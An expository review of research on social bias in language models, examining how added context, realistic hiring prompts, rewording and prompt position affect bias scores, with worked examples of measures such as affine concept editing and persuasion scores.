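The categories also differ roughly as we would expect if training were narrow. Gender, which researchers have studied most, had the lowest bias score with traits, about 0.13, and caste had the highest, at 0.59. But caste already had a fairly high score with labels, about 0.24, so models may have had little caution about caste to lose.

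Three commercial models did better, but they also abstained less often when traits replaced labels. The abstention rate fell from 98% to 69% for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 97% to 80% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and from 91% to 42% for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini's overall bias score was still 0.00, and Vedula and colleagues conclude that its guesses are not systematically stereotyped. That average is misleading because the model tended to guess with the stereotype for region (0.36) and against it for religion, gender and social class (−0.15 to −0.19). Each category had at most 100 questions, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

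A separate test with a similar name found much smaller effects. In *The Dentist is an involved parent, the bartender is not* (2025), GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 7 points for sexual orientation and 6 for race when BBQ items were rewritten to only imply people's identities. For religion, accuracy rose from 86.9% to 89.3%. According to the paper, words like "Muslim" make the model overcautious, so it declines to answer even when the text settles the question. A model whose caution depends on labels can therefore make mistakes both with and without them.

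New questions are another way to look for narrow training, because a model cannot have seen them before. *BanglaBBQ* (Gomes, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) adapted 140 BBQ templates to Bangladesh and added hundreds of new ones about local stereotypes, such as those about divorced women or graduates of religious schools. The same four models showed more bias on the new questions than on the adapted ones. Gomes and colleagues rightly treat this comparison as purely descriptive, since the new questions are also about different stereotypes. Among the new templates, the models were more biased on those that local annotators had recognised as common stereotypes than on those the annotators had rejected, so the strength of a stereotype matters as well as its novelty.

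### How deep the caution goes

Fairness training would be easier to lose if it only changed a model's choice of words late in its computation. Cassese, Puccetti and Esuli (2025), in *Prompt-based Bias Control in Large Language Models*, looked for something like this with the logit lens, which converts the activations at an intermediate layer into the words the model would produce if it stopped there. They gave three small models sentences with a blank, such as "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", and compared the probabilities of a stereotyped word, an opposite word and an unrelated one. Half of the prompts also asked for a word free from stereotypes.

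For sentences about race, that request lowered the stereotyped word's relative probability in Llama-3.1-8B from 63% to 53% at the last layer but made almost no difference in the middle of the model. The stereotyped word remained the most likely of the three at the last layer in all three models.

The middle layers are weak evidence that the stereotype remains intact beneath the cautious output, although the result looks that way. At those layers, each of the three words, including the unrelated one, had a probability of about one third with or without the request. The lens apparently couldn't detect a stereotype there, so it couldn't have detected its removal either. The experiment also tested an instruction rather than training, which may work differently.

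### Job applications with a real employer

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether fairness on simple prompts carries over to realistic ones. They told models to act as a screening agent and decide whether to interview a candidate for an information technology job. Each of 111 real résumés appeared under different names and pronouns, such as Tamika Williams (she/her) and Todd Baker (he/him). They measured bias as the difference in interview rates between demographic groups.

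Every prompt contained one of four instructions against discrimination, and the results are averages over the four. The simple prompts contained little besides this instruction and the résumé. The realistic ones added the name of an employer, such as Meta or General Motors, and a long description of its culture from its careers page. Meta's description also listed its office locations.

With simple prompts, the race gap in four open models was about 2 percentage points or less. With Meta's details, all four became biased, and the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer only yes or no. The largest average gap in the study was 12 points.

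In these three models, asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the decision removed the gap that Meta's description had caused. The gap returned when the prompt also said that the company wanted only the top 10% of candidates. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet in this test because the newer model rejected nearly everyone.) The 10% rule is an instruction about how strict to be, not situational context, so the gap's return does not show an effect of added facts.

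In a follow-up with a slightly looser limit, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name changed, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender. For example, candidates named Williams and Baker had the same military IT background. The model called Williams's skills "transferable" and recommended an interview, but it rejected Baker partly for lacking experience at modern technology companies.

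The simple prompts made the decision too easy, so the greater bias with realistic prompts doesn't necessarily mean that detail switched off the models' fairness training. Gemma-2 27B interviewed 95% of candidates with simple prompts and 80% with realistic ones. For Mistral, the rate fell from 87% to 40%. When nearly everyone gets an interview, a preference for one group can have little effect on who is chosen.

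To estimate roughly how much this matters, suppose that candidates' scores follow a bell curve, everyone above a cut-off gets an interview, and one group receives a fixed bonus. A bonus that creates a 2-point gap when 87% of candidates get interviews creates a gap of about 3.6 points when 40% do. Mistral's gap reached 11 points, so the stricter decision explains only a small part of the increase. At Gemma-2's interview rates, however, the same bonus would produce a gap nearly three times as large with the realistic prompt as with the simple one, even with no loss of caution.

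The gap's return under the 10% rule also fits this account. A fair comparison would adjust the strictness of the simple prompt until both versions produced the same interview rate.

### Removing race and gender from the calculation

Karvonen and Marks then tried to make the models fair by changing their activations with a technique called affine concept editing. It relies on the idea that a model represents a concept such as race as a direction in the space of possible activations. Moving an activation one way along that direction makes the candidate more "White" to later layers, and moving it the other way makes the candidate more "Black". The procedure for each layer has four steps.

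1. Run the model on prompts about White candidates and on prompts about Black candidates, and average the activations for each group. Call the averages r₁ and r₂.
2. Subtract one average from the other, and divide each number in the result by its usual spread, σ, so that naturally large numbers do not dominate. Rescale the result to length 1. This is the race direction, u.
3. Calculate how far along that direction each group's average lies, by multiplying it by u number by number and adding up the products. The midpoint between the two groups is b.
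4. While the model processes a real application, move every activation v along u until it lies at the midpoint.

In symbols:

u = (r₁ − r₂) / σ, rescaled to length 1

b = ½ (r₁ · u + r₂ · u)

new v = v − (v · u − b) u

If the White average is 3 and the Black average is 1, the midpoint is 2. An activation at 3.4 moves down by 1.4, and one at 0.8 moves up by 1.2. Both end up at 2, so later layers can no longer use this direction to tell the candidates apart. The researchers did the same for gender and subtracted both corrections at every token in every layer.

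They used short artificial scenarios about decisions such as hiring and lending to find the directions, which they then applied to the real résumés. In the four open models, the edit usually reduced the gaps to under 1 point and always to under 2.5. It lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

The edit also worked when the résumés were anonymous and only a college suggested the candidate's race. The models favoured candidates in alumni groups from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, over candidates in groups from Georgetown and Emory. The models were probably using the college to infer race, not just prestige or region, because directions that came from explicit information about race in other prompts shrank this gap too.

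This is better evidence about causes than attention weights, because the researchers changed the model's activations and saw its decision change. It shows that information about the candidate's race or gender produced most of the gap. If the gap had come from random sensitivity to wording, moving activations along a race direction shouldn't have removed it so consistently.

Removing the gap by erasing information about race does not show why the realistic prompts increased it. The context may have drawn attention to the name, weakened a trained habit or merely made the decision closer. Each explanation requires the model to represent race, so erasing that information would remove the gap in every case. To show that context weakened the effect of fairness training, researchers would have to identify what that training changed inside the model and find that it is less active with the realistic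 prompts.

The edit also raised Gemma-3 12B's interview rate with realistic prompts by 13.5 points, from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias. But even if the model had disadvantaged both White and male candidates by 12 points, raising everyone to the level of the favoured groups would add only 12 points to the average, so the edit must have changed something else about the decision too.

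### A preference for Black and female candidates

Wherever realistic context produced a gap, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. This counts against the view that models give stereotyped content too much weight. Stereotypes about technical work in the United States favour White people and men, so a model that relied on them more heavily should have shifted towards White and male candidates.

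One possible cause was the careers page, which says that Meta needs many different voices. Karvonen and Marks therefore deleted the section on accessibility and engagement, which contains most of the language about diversity. The gaps stayed about the same size. Some similar language remained, since the rest of the text still says that Meta aims to "Serve everyone" and that its tools level the playing field for businesses. But a description of Palantir, a data company, for a job in Texas led to gaps in the same direction, which makes Meta's wording a less likely cause.

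The direction of the bias is also hard to reconcile with the idea of narrow fairness training. If training had hidden an old preference for White men, added context should have brought that preference back. The idea works only if training taught the model two habits: ignoring a candidate's group, and avoiding harm to groups that often face discrimination. Realistic prompts would then weaken the first habit but not the second.

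Some independent evidence supports the claim that training created the new preference. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models about 24,000 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or typically White. GPT-3.5, from 2023, called back candidates with White names 2.1 points more often, similar to the gap a large field experiment found among American employers. Nine of the 13 later models significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and the other four showed no clear gap. Gao and colleagues think changes in training after 2023 are the likely reason. However, they tested only one model from the earlier period, and nobody compared the same model before and after fairness training.

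The old pattern can also persist in decisions that fairness tests seldom cover. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models rated women as more qualified than men with identical résumés and were more likely to hire them, but recommended lower pay for them. Some models recommended about 89 cents for women for every dollar they recommended for men. We would expect this result from narrow training, because bias tests cover salary advice much less often than hiring.

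Other kinds of context can push hiring decisions the opposite way. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) varied the wording of job advertisements given to six small models. Words such as "competitive" and "decisive" lowered women's scores, and phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered those of non-White candidates. In the gender test, the job titles changed along with the wording, with a "Regional Director" post in the competitive version and a "Patient Care Coordinator" post in the cooperative one. In the race test, each pair of advertisements had the same title, so that result is easier to attribute to wording. If context merely weakened a general habit of caution, its effects should not differ so much with its wording. At least some of the bias seems to come from the information about the employer in the context.

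### Tests on newer models

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) reused Karvonen and Marks's résumés to test seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast. An automated program proposed possible biases, tested each by editing the résumés, and reported only those that the models rarely gave as a reason. It found that five of the seven models preferred women and five preferred Black-sounding names or similar cues. The gaps were mostly 3 to 5 points, compared with 6 to 12 in the original study. Arcuschin and colleagues attribute the smaller gaps to their models' reasoning before each decision, and note that their strict statistical tests make the figures lower bounds.

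This confirms the direction of the bias but not the effect of context, because the experiment did not compare the full prompt with a bare one. Gao and colleagues' audit, which includes models released as late as April 2026, also lacks this comparison. In the audit, GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap for race or gender, even though it had to answer yes or no without reasoning first. The audit's prompts named a real company, a job title and a location but did not describe the company's culture. This puts them roughly on the boundary between Karvonen and Marks's simple and realistic prompts, so the lack of a significant gap in the audit does not rule out one when the prompt includes a full careers page. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of simple and realistic prompts for the leading models of late 2026.

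## The view that context makes answers unstable rather than more biased

Added detail may have no consistent effect on bias. Suppose a model answers 100 questions like the one about the irritable candidate, first in a bare version and then with neutral details added. On 15 questions it switches from an unbiased answer to a biased one, and on 15 others it does the opposite. Thirty answers have changed, but it gives as many biased answers as before. A researcher who reported only the first 15 would wrongly conclude that detail makes the model more biased.

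Researchers agree that bias scores depend on the prompt, but the evidence that these changes have no consistent direction is much weaker.

### An irrelevant pronoun

Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, tested whether adding an uninformative sentence changes a model's assumptions about gender. They used 360 sentence templates about pairs of people, such as a mechanic and a customer. In one, the mechanic calls to tell the customer that BLANK has completed the repair, and the model must replace BLANK with "she" or "he". BLANK can only refer to the mechanic, whose gender is unknown, so an unbiased model would choose each pronoun half the time.

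Each template appeared in five settings:

- alone
- after a sentence about the same two people in which the customer is "she" (the mechanic calls to say that her car will be ready in the morning)
- after the same sentence with a masculine pronoun for the customer
- after "The sky is blue."
- after "North is south."

With the template alone, Phi-4, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B leaned towards "he", Llama 3.1 8B leaned slightly towards "she", and GPT-OSS 20B had little overall preference. In every model except Gemma, the choices correlated with how feminine people consider each role. When a sentence with a pronoun came before the template, these correlations weakened, and the only one still significant was in Llama, after a masculine pronoun.

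The customer's pronoun had become the best predictor of the mechanic's pronoun in most models. Even in Llama, where its influence was weakest, it predicted the answer better than stereotypes did. All five models tended to repeat the customer's pronoun, especially when it was feminine. Stereotypes weren't a strong predictor even with the template alone, when they generally predicted less than the order in which the prompt listed "she" and "he".

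The longer prompts made the models less biased when measured only by stereotypes. But the models did not become fairer, because guessing a mechanic's gender from a customer's pronoun is just as unfounded as guessing it from the job. A researcher could find a stereotype with one prompt and miss it with the other.

But the changes were far from random. The sentences about the sky and the north generally had much smaller effects than the ones with pronouns. Repetition would also be expected from contextual entrainment, the tendency to favour words already in the prompt. If a pronoun pushes nearly every answer the same way, little variation remains for stereotypes to explain, so the correlation may still exist but be hidden.

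Some of the apparent instability could also come from models misreading the sentences. When Kumar and colleagues asked which of the two people the blank referred to, accuracy ranged from 45% for Qwen to 74% for Phi-4 and Gemma. If a model takes the blank to refer to the customer, repeating the customer's pronoun is consistent with that reading.

### Is it only repetition?

The templates come in pairs. In one sentence the blank is the mechanic, in the other it is the customer, and either sentence can come first. To check whether the models were merely repeating a pronoun, the researchers counted "she" as 1 and "he" as −1 and calculated this score for each of 180 pairs:

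score = |agreement in order 1 − agreement in order 2| − (change in the mechanic's average + change in the customer's average)

Agreement is the average product of the two pronouns. It is 1 if they always match and −1 if they always differ. The last two terms are the sizes of the changes in each person's average pronoun between the two orders. A model that always repeats the first pronoun has an agreement of 1 in both orders, so its score cannot be positive. A positive score means agreement differs between the two orders by more than the changes in the averages can explain.

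The share of pairs with a positive score was 19% for Qwen, 22% for Llama, 27% for GPT-OSS, 39% for Gemma and 52% for Phi-4. Kumar and colleagues conclude that in these cases the model has no stable bias for the context to shift, and that it forms its bias anew in each context.

That conclusion is too strong, because the score only rules out repetition that is equally strong in both orders. Suppose a model repeats the first pronoun 90% of the time when the blank is the mechanic and 60% of the time when it is the customer. If the first pronoun is "she" half the time, the agreement is 0.8 in one order and 0.2 in the other, and the averages stay at zero. The score is then 0.6, even though the model is only repeating the pronoun.

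The percentages also depend on the order in which the prompt lists the pronouns. In GPT-OSS, more than a quarter of pairs had a positive score when "he" came first, but only 3% did when "she" came first. A pair counts towards the totals if it qualifies in either order. The published formula can also never produce a positive score, because it calculates agreement by multiplying the two pronouns' averages. The reported figures presumably come from how often the pronouns actually matched.

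### Gossip, audience and date

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Contextual StereoSet*, varied the context much more widely. They used items from StereoSet, in which a model chooses among a stereotyped completion, one that contradicts the stereotype and an unrelated one. They put a short premise before each item, combining one of 12 countries, one of five years from 1990 to 2030, one of three styles (gossip, conversation or direct statement) and an observer who was either similar or dissimilar. Six models answered 50 items in each of the 360 resulting contexts.

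The table shows how much more often the models chose the stereotype, in percentage points.

| Model | Gossip instead of direct statement | Dissimilar instead of similar observer | 1990 instead of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +4.1 | +0.1 | +5.1 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | +3.1 | +13.3 | +6.4 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | +4.0 | +1.8 | +3.2 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | +7.0 | +3.0 | +9.1 |
| Grok 4.1 | +1.0 | +11.7 | +2.6 |
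| Qwen3-235B | +4.8 | +3.2 | +4.9 |

Some of these differences are too small to be statistically significant, including Grok's for gossip and three of the six for the observer. But all 18 are positive, which would be unlikely if context moved answers in no consistent direction.

A larger test used 4,229 items, 72 contexts and eight models, two of which had also been in the first test. The year had the same effect in all eight models, but the effect of gossip varied. Gossip increased stereotyped choices in Claude, Gemini, Grok and MiMo V2 Flash, and reduced them by up to 2.6 points in Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral 7B. In Llama 3.3 70B, the reduction appeared in only one of the two item formats. The same context can have opposite effects on different models, so testing only Claude or only Mistral would lead to the wrong general rule.

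Basu and Chakraborty also compared the contexts with simpler prompts for the two Llamas and Mistral. On average, the contexts reduced stereotyped choices by 2 to 17 percentage points. With the contexts, the two smaller models chose the stereotype 34% to 37% of the time, close to the one third expected from random picking, so the extra text may have made their answers more random rather than fairer. Llama 3.3 70B still chose the stereotype 51% to 61% of the time, well above chance, and its reductions were only 2 to 6 points.

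The test also may not measure bias. The model has to pick the option "most people would consider typical", which it could do from knowledge of stereotypes without relying on them. If people held more stereotypes in 1990, a well-informed model should choose stereotyped options more often for that year. The paper's hiring example has the same problem. When asked which candidate most hiring managers would prefer, GPT-3.5 chose a Howard University graduate 20% of the time for 2024 and 2% for 1985, which may be a fair description of the two periods.

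Basu and Chakraborty accept this objection and claim only to measure sensitivity to context. The objection is weaker when the added context is about an observer, because what most people in a country consider typical should hardly depend on who is listening.

### A measure without a direction

It helps to have a measure of how much a context changes an answer, whatever the direction. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, define two. The persuasion score of a context c for a given question is

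persuasion(c) = Σ p(a | c) × ln[p(a | c) / p(a)],

where the sum runs over the possible answers a, p(a | c) is the probability of an answer with that context, and p(a) is its average probability over all contexts. The susceptibility score of the question is the average persuasion score of the contexts. Both scores are zero if context makes no difference.

Suppose two descriptions of the job interview are equally common. With the first, the model answers "poor fit" 60% of the time and otherwise recommends asking what is wrong. With the second, it answers "poor fit" 20% of the time, so the average is 40%.

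- The first description has a persuasion score of 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.6), or about 0.081.
- The second has a score of 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6), or about 0.092.
- The question's susceptibility is the average of the two, about 0.086.

The two descriptions are almost equally persuasive, although one makes the model more biased than average and the other less. A high susceptibility score is therefore evidence that the model's answers are unstable, but it cannot show whether context does harm.

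Du and colleagues calculated these scores for six models from Pythia, a family of small research models, on 122 types of factual question. In every model, contexts that mentioned the person or thing in the question were more persuasive than contexts that did not, for at least 83% of question types. This matches the weak effect of the sentence about the sky.

Answers about real people and things were often less susceptible to context than answers about invented ones, presumably because the model already had some information about them from training. It has no such information about a job candidate, so its answers about the candidate may be especially easy to change. But Pythia models were not trained to follow instructions, and current models may behave differently.

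### Changing only the wording

If answers are as unstable as this view suggests, they should change even when the added or altered words mean nothing new, and to some extent they do. Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki (2025), in *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations*, gave BBQ questions to 26 open models in ten formats, which differed in details such as the instruction and whether the options had capital letters. On ambiguous questions about gender, each model's highest and lowest bias scores were 2 to 22 points apart on a scale from −100 to 100.

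The ranking of the models also changed. Hida and colleagues compared rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. For the two formats whose rankings differed most, τ was 0.43, so about 28% of model pairs were in the opposite order.

Some of this instability occurs even when the wording stays the same. Gan, Dong and Li (2026), in *BiAxisBias*, asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whether they agreed with 200 stereotyped statements. Over five equivalent wordings of the question, 17.1% of the answers changed at least once. When the researchers repeated an identical prompt three times for some of the statements, 6.3% of the answers changed. With three different wordings, an average of 10.5% changed, so more than half of the apparent effect of rewording would have occurred without it.

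Few studies of added context include this control. Without it, a count of changed answers exaggerates the effect of context, and a researcher who looks only at the changes towards bias will find some even if the context has no effect.

Rewording can also change how often a model answers rather than how biased its answers are. In *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), GPT-6 Luna rated the intelligence of people in different places. Its ratings were lower where infant mortality was higher, and this pattern held under every rewording except one. But when the places were given as coordinates, reversing the rating scale increased refusals from 10% to 61%. A bias score that counts refusals as unbiased answers would have improved a lot.

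The size of a bias often varies more than its direction. When Gomes and colleagues tried three prompt wordings on their Bangladeshi questions, GPT-4.1-mini's bias score in English ranged from 0.26 to 0.48. All three models they tested favoured the stereotype with every wording, in both English and Bangla.

Some format changes have a predictable effect. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, asked models about one person at a time (should the school hire Mary?) or made them choose between two (Mary or James?). Choosing between two people generally produced much larger gender gaps. On BBQ questions, the increase was significant in nine of the ten main models. When the text contained the answer, the difference between the formats disappeared.

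This is partly because a model can say yes to both Mary and James but can't choose both. But the preferences were consistent within each kind of question, which random instability would not produce. The models favoured women when handing out benefits, gave stereotyped answers to BBQ questions and attributed toxic remarks to men.

### Moving the same information

The position of context can also vary. Companies that build on a language model usually write a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) asked six commercial models to describe 50 demographic groups, and revealed the user's identity in either the system prompt or the user's message. For each group, they measured how much the negativity of the description varied with the user's identity.

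In five of the six models, this variation was larger when the identity was in the system prompt. The difference was greatest in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 0.335 out of a maximum of 1, and almost zero in GPT-4o mini. Claude described centrists as defenders of economic inequality when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, but as pragmatic and mostly middle-class when the user's message did.

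Position may not be the cause, however, because the wording differed too. The user's message was only "I am" followed by the identity, while the system prompt also told the model to answer in a way "that stays true to the nature of this identity". A model that slants its description of centrists for a socialist may just be following that instruction. To isolate the effect of position, Neumann and colleagues would have had to put the same sentence in both places.

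The models also ranked cases for scarce resources, such as organ transplants. The rankings again depended on where the identity appeared, but the extra instruction affects this comparison too.

### Stable patterns and changing levels

The best evidence against instability is in *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave four open models sentences with two occupations and a pronoun, and asked which person the pronoun referred to. An occupation's bias is how much more often the model chooses it when the pronoun is "he" than when it is "she". They measured this first from the probabilities the model gave to each possible continuation, then with a multiple-choice prompt, with and without worked examples.

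Across 40 occupations, each model's biases before and after prompting had a correlation of at least 0.94. The occupations a model treated as male or female stayed that way, mostly in the same order. On BBQ questions, the correlation was at least 0.98 for age but only moderate for nationality (as low as 0.42) and sexual orientation (as low as 0.47).

The amount of bias changed much more than the pattern. In Llama 3 70B, the average size of the occupational biases fell from 22.0% to 9.9% with a plain multiple-choice prompt. The amount can change without the pattern changing because multiplying all the scores by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, doesn't affect their correlation with the original scores.

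| Occupation | Original bias | Halved | Raised by 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter | +40 | +20 | +70 |
| Designer | +10 | +5 | +40 |
| Nurse | −40 | −20 | −10 |
| Average size | 30 | 15 | 40 |

Both new columns have a correlation of exactly 1 with the original, although one is half as biased and the other is a third more biased. Similarly, if a new wording adds ten points to every model's score, the ranking of the models stays the same. The ranking changes only when the wording affects some models more than others, and models with similar scores swap places most easily. In the study by Gan and colleagues, each model's score varied by 5 to 14 points between wordings, but for four of the five wordings the ranking was almost the same as the overall ranking.

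A high correlation is therefore evidence against the idea that context reshuffles a model's biases, but not against the idea that it makes them all larger.

Neutral additions changed the bias of Llama 3 8B very little. When Sivakumar and colleagues put statements such as "all people are alive" before the question, the average bias was 28.9%, compared with 27.8% without the statements. The biases with the neutral statements had a correlation of 0.98 with the original biases. Only statements that contradicted the stereotypes, such as "all flautists are men" and "all drummers are women", reversed the pattern, with a correlation of −0.62.

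This helps explain why Kumar and colleagues found that stereotypes faded. Their uninformative sentence contained a gendered pronoun, which gave the models a new cue to follow. "All people are alive" contains no such cue. Disrupting the pattern seems to require a competing cue, not just extra text.

Averages also look more stable than single answers. In *Lost in Translation*, Harsh Kumar (2026) tested ten open models on 362 English items and reworded versions of them, scoring each item from 0 to 1 by how strongly the model preferred the stereotype. The change in an item's score had a standard deviation of 0.20, and the correlation between original and reworded scores was 0.48. But a model's average score typically moved by 0.008, about what chance would produce, because the changes in individual items cancelled out. Sivakumar and colleagues averaged over many sentences for each occupation,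 which removes most of this noise.

### Can instability explain the rise in overattribution?

Knipper and colleagues reported results for all eight biases, including those that improved. But with eight biases, one might get worse by chance, and that one will attract the most attention.

If prompt detail moved each bias up or down at random, the chance of at least seven of the eight moving the same way, as seven did between Level 1 and Level 5, would be only 7%. Overattribution's change is also too far from the others to look like part of the same random variation. The other seven resistance scores rose by an average of 7.0 points, with a standard deviation of 4.2. Overattribution's score fell by 12.8 points, which puts it 19.8 points, or nearly five standard deviations, below that average.

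Instability could still explain why the overattribution score fell. The jumps cancel out over hundreds of items, but this score is based on only 20 templates, and it might not have fallen with 20 different stories.

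## The view that context usually reduces bias and only some kinds of detail do harm

If 20 different stories could have reversed the fall in overattribution scores, the content of the added sentences may matter more than their number. On this view, models often give biased answers because a bare prompt leaves out information a careful judge would want. Adding context would therefore usually reduce bias, and harm would come from a few kinds of detail that seem relevant but aren't.

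The overall pattern in the 45-model study fits this view, since six of the eight biases weakened at Level 2, which introduces situational context. Overattribution is harder to reconcile with it. A supporter can say that the Level 2 sentences in those scenarios were of a harmful kind, but this is an explanation only if the harmful kinds are defined before anyone looks at the results.

### How context can help

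The simplest way context can reduce bias is by answering the question. If the prompt reveals who forgot the names at the book club, the model no longer has to choose between guessing and abstaining. Context can also supply a base rate, which GPT-4o used correctly when the person's description was bland. It can make the task clearer, as when the word "compute" led the same model to do a calculation it had skipped.

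For overattribution, the most important thing context can supply is a cause for the behaviour other than character. Suppose that 10% of job candidates are habitually bad-tempered, and that 60% of them seem irritable in interviews, compared with 10% of other candidates. For a candidate who seems irritable,

odds of a bad temper = (1/9) × (0.6/0.1) = 6/9,

which is a probability of 40%. Now the manager adds that the candidate's train was cancelled and that they waited two hours on a cold platform. After a morning like that, perhaps 80% of bad-tempered people and 40% of others would seem irritable. The odds fall to (1/9) × (0.8/0.4), or 2/9, which is 18%. Bad-tempered and good-tempered people are equally likely to have their trains cancelled, so the delay is no evidence about temper by itself. It lowers the estimate because it makes the irritability less informative.

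### One prompt in six versions

The table adds one sentence at a time to the bare interview prompt and shows what probability a person reasoning soundly from these made-up figures would assign to a bad temper.

| Kind of detail | Added sentence | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 40% |
| Diagnostic fact | Two former managers describe outbursts at staff. | 77% |
| Situational cause | The candidate's train was cancelled and they waited two hours in the cold. | 18% |
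| Neutral filler | We met in the small office behind the loading bay. | 40% |
| Stereotyped description | The candidate is 61 and carries a paper diary. | 40% |
| Stated opinion | I think this person is a poor fit, but I'm not sure. | about 40% |

The figure of 77% assumes that such reports are five times as common for bad-tempered people, whatever their mood at the interview. The stereotyped description does not change the probability if temper is unrelated to age and diaries. The manager's opinion adds little if it rests only on the mood that the prompt already describes. A situational cause is strictly a kind of diagnostic detail, but it has its own row because overattribution means neglecting such causes.

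A model should therefore answer "poor fit" more often after reading about the outbursts, even if a test counts that answer as biased. With the last three additions, any large shift in its answers is a mistake.

### Facts that settle the question

The answerable versions of BBQ questions are the largest test of diagnostic facts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, includes these results for four recent models. The bias score is positive if answers lean towards stereotypes and negative if they lean away.

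| Model | Correct, ambiguous | Correct, settled | Bias score, settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.6% | 72.4% | +1.77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 82.1% | −2.00% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.9% | 84.1% | −1.84% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 100% | 89.9% | −0.91% |

All four models did worse when the text contained the answer, but their bias scores are close to zero, so the errors hardly favour stereotypes. Anthropic takes the negative scores to mean that the model is slightly more likely to answer "cannot be determined" when the right answer would confirm a stereotype. If all of Mythos 5.1's errors were abstentions and half of the right answers fitted a stereotype, it would have abstained on about 11% of questions whose answer confirmed a stereotype and 9% of those whose answer contradicted one.

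We would expect the opposite if a little added detail weakened trained caution. The caution seems to persist even when it is no longer needed, at least when the added detail is only a sentence or two. Context also can't reduce bias much in these models on this test, because the models almost never guess when the question is ambiguous.

Weaker models have more to gain from context. Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models*, tested six models on BBQ items about two people who differ in two ways, such as a Latino taxi driver and a White dentist whom store security has stopped. On items about race and gender, Llama 3 8B was right 24% of the time when the question was ambiguous and 74% when the text gave the answer. Some of that gain is automatic, because a model that always named one of the two people at random would get none of the ambiguous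 questions right and about half of the others.

Stereotypes can still influence a model's answer when the context settles the question. On items about race and social class, all six models were more accurate when the right answer fitted the stereotype, by 10 to 18 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 80% of the time when the answer fitted and 67% when it did not. In the shoplifting item, a model can fail to name the dentist even though, according to the text, the police found stolen goods on him.

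Boufaied and colleagues report the reverse for race and gender, where five of the six models seemed more accurate when the answer contradicted the stereotype. This finding is doubtful because, in their table, the accuracy on those items is identical to the bias score for all six models, although the two measure different things. One column was probably copied into the other by mistake.

So there is strong evidence that models use a fact that settles the answer, and good evidence that they use it less reliably when it contradicts a stereotype about class. This evidence doesn't apply to detail that doesn't settle the answer.

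Telling a model to avoid bias is a poor substitute for giving it the relevant facts. *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* (Yang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) tested three such instructions on older models: asking the model to reconsider its answer, adding a short phrase about bias, and asking for step-by-step reasoning about bias. With GPT-3.5, the share of correct answers to ambiguous BBQ questions rose from 79% to between 87% and 98%. On questions that the text did answer, it fell from 89% to between 53% and 71%, mostly because the model answered "unknown" more often. The instructions made the model less likely to name anyone, whether or not the text had the answer.

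In one extreme case, the short phrase raised Mistral 7B's accuracy on ambiguous questions from 36% to 90% but lowered it on settled ones from 77% to 17%. Testing only the ambiguous questions would have shown a large improvement and missed the decline.

### A cause for the behaviour

*Debiasing Large Language Models toward Social Factors in Online Behavior Analytics* (Salemi, Krishnan and Purohit, 2026) comes closest to testing context as a way to reduce attribution bias. In separate tasks, Salemi and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B to classify tweets from natural disasters by the writer's intent, such as seeking or offering help, and by theme, such as volunteering, damaged infrastructure or people affected by the disaster.

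In one tweet, someone shares a link for anyone whose horses need shelter from a wildfire. Asked only to think step by step, Llama 3 classified the tweet as seeking help because it mentions a need for shelter. It changed its answer to offering help after first working out that the writer wanted to connect horse owners with a resource.

The method has three steps:

1. The model reads the tweet and writes down either the writer's goal (for the intent task) or a summary of the tweet (for the theme task).
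2. The researchers add this text to the prompt as a hint, and the model reasons about the tweet with the hint in view.
3. The model chooses a category.

The baseline omits the first step and only asks the model to think step by step. The table compares the two on English tweets using macro-F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100 that gives rare and common categories equal weight.

| Task and event | Llama 3 | Mistral |
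|---|---|---|
| Intent, Lilac fire | 80.8 → 88.7 | 77.6 → 81.8 |
| Intent, Thomas fire | 82.5 → 86.2 | 79.4 → 87.4 |
| Theme, Alberta floods | 74.0 → 79.3 | 81.0 → 82.8 |
| Theme, Colorado floods | 79.4 → 83.2 | 83.6 → 84.8 |

Gemma also improved, reaching 83.8 and 86.2 on the two intent tests and gaining about 1.5 points on each theme test. In eight of 12 tests on tweets in Spanish, Italian and Haitian Creole, the added knowledge worked better than both the baseline and telling the model to remove bias from its answer.

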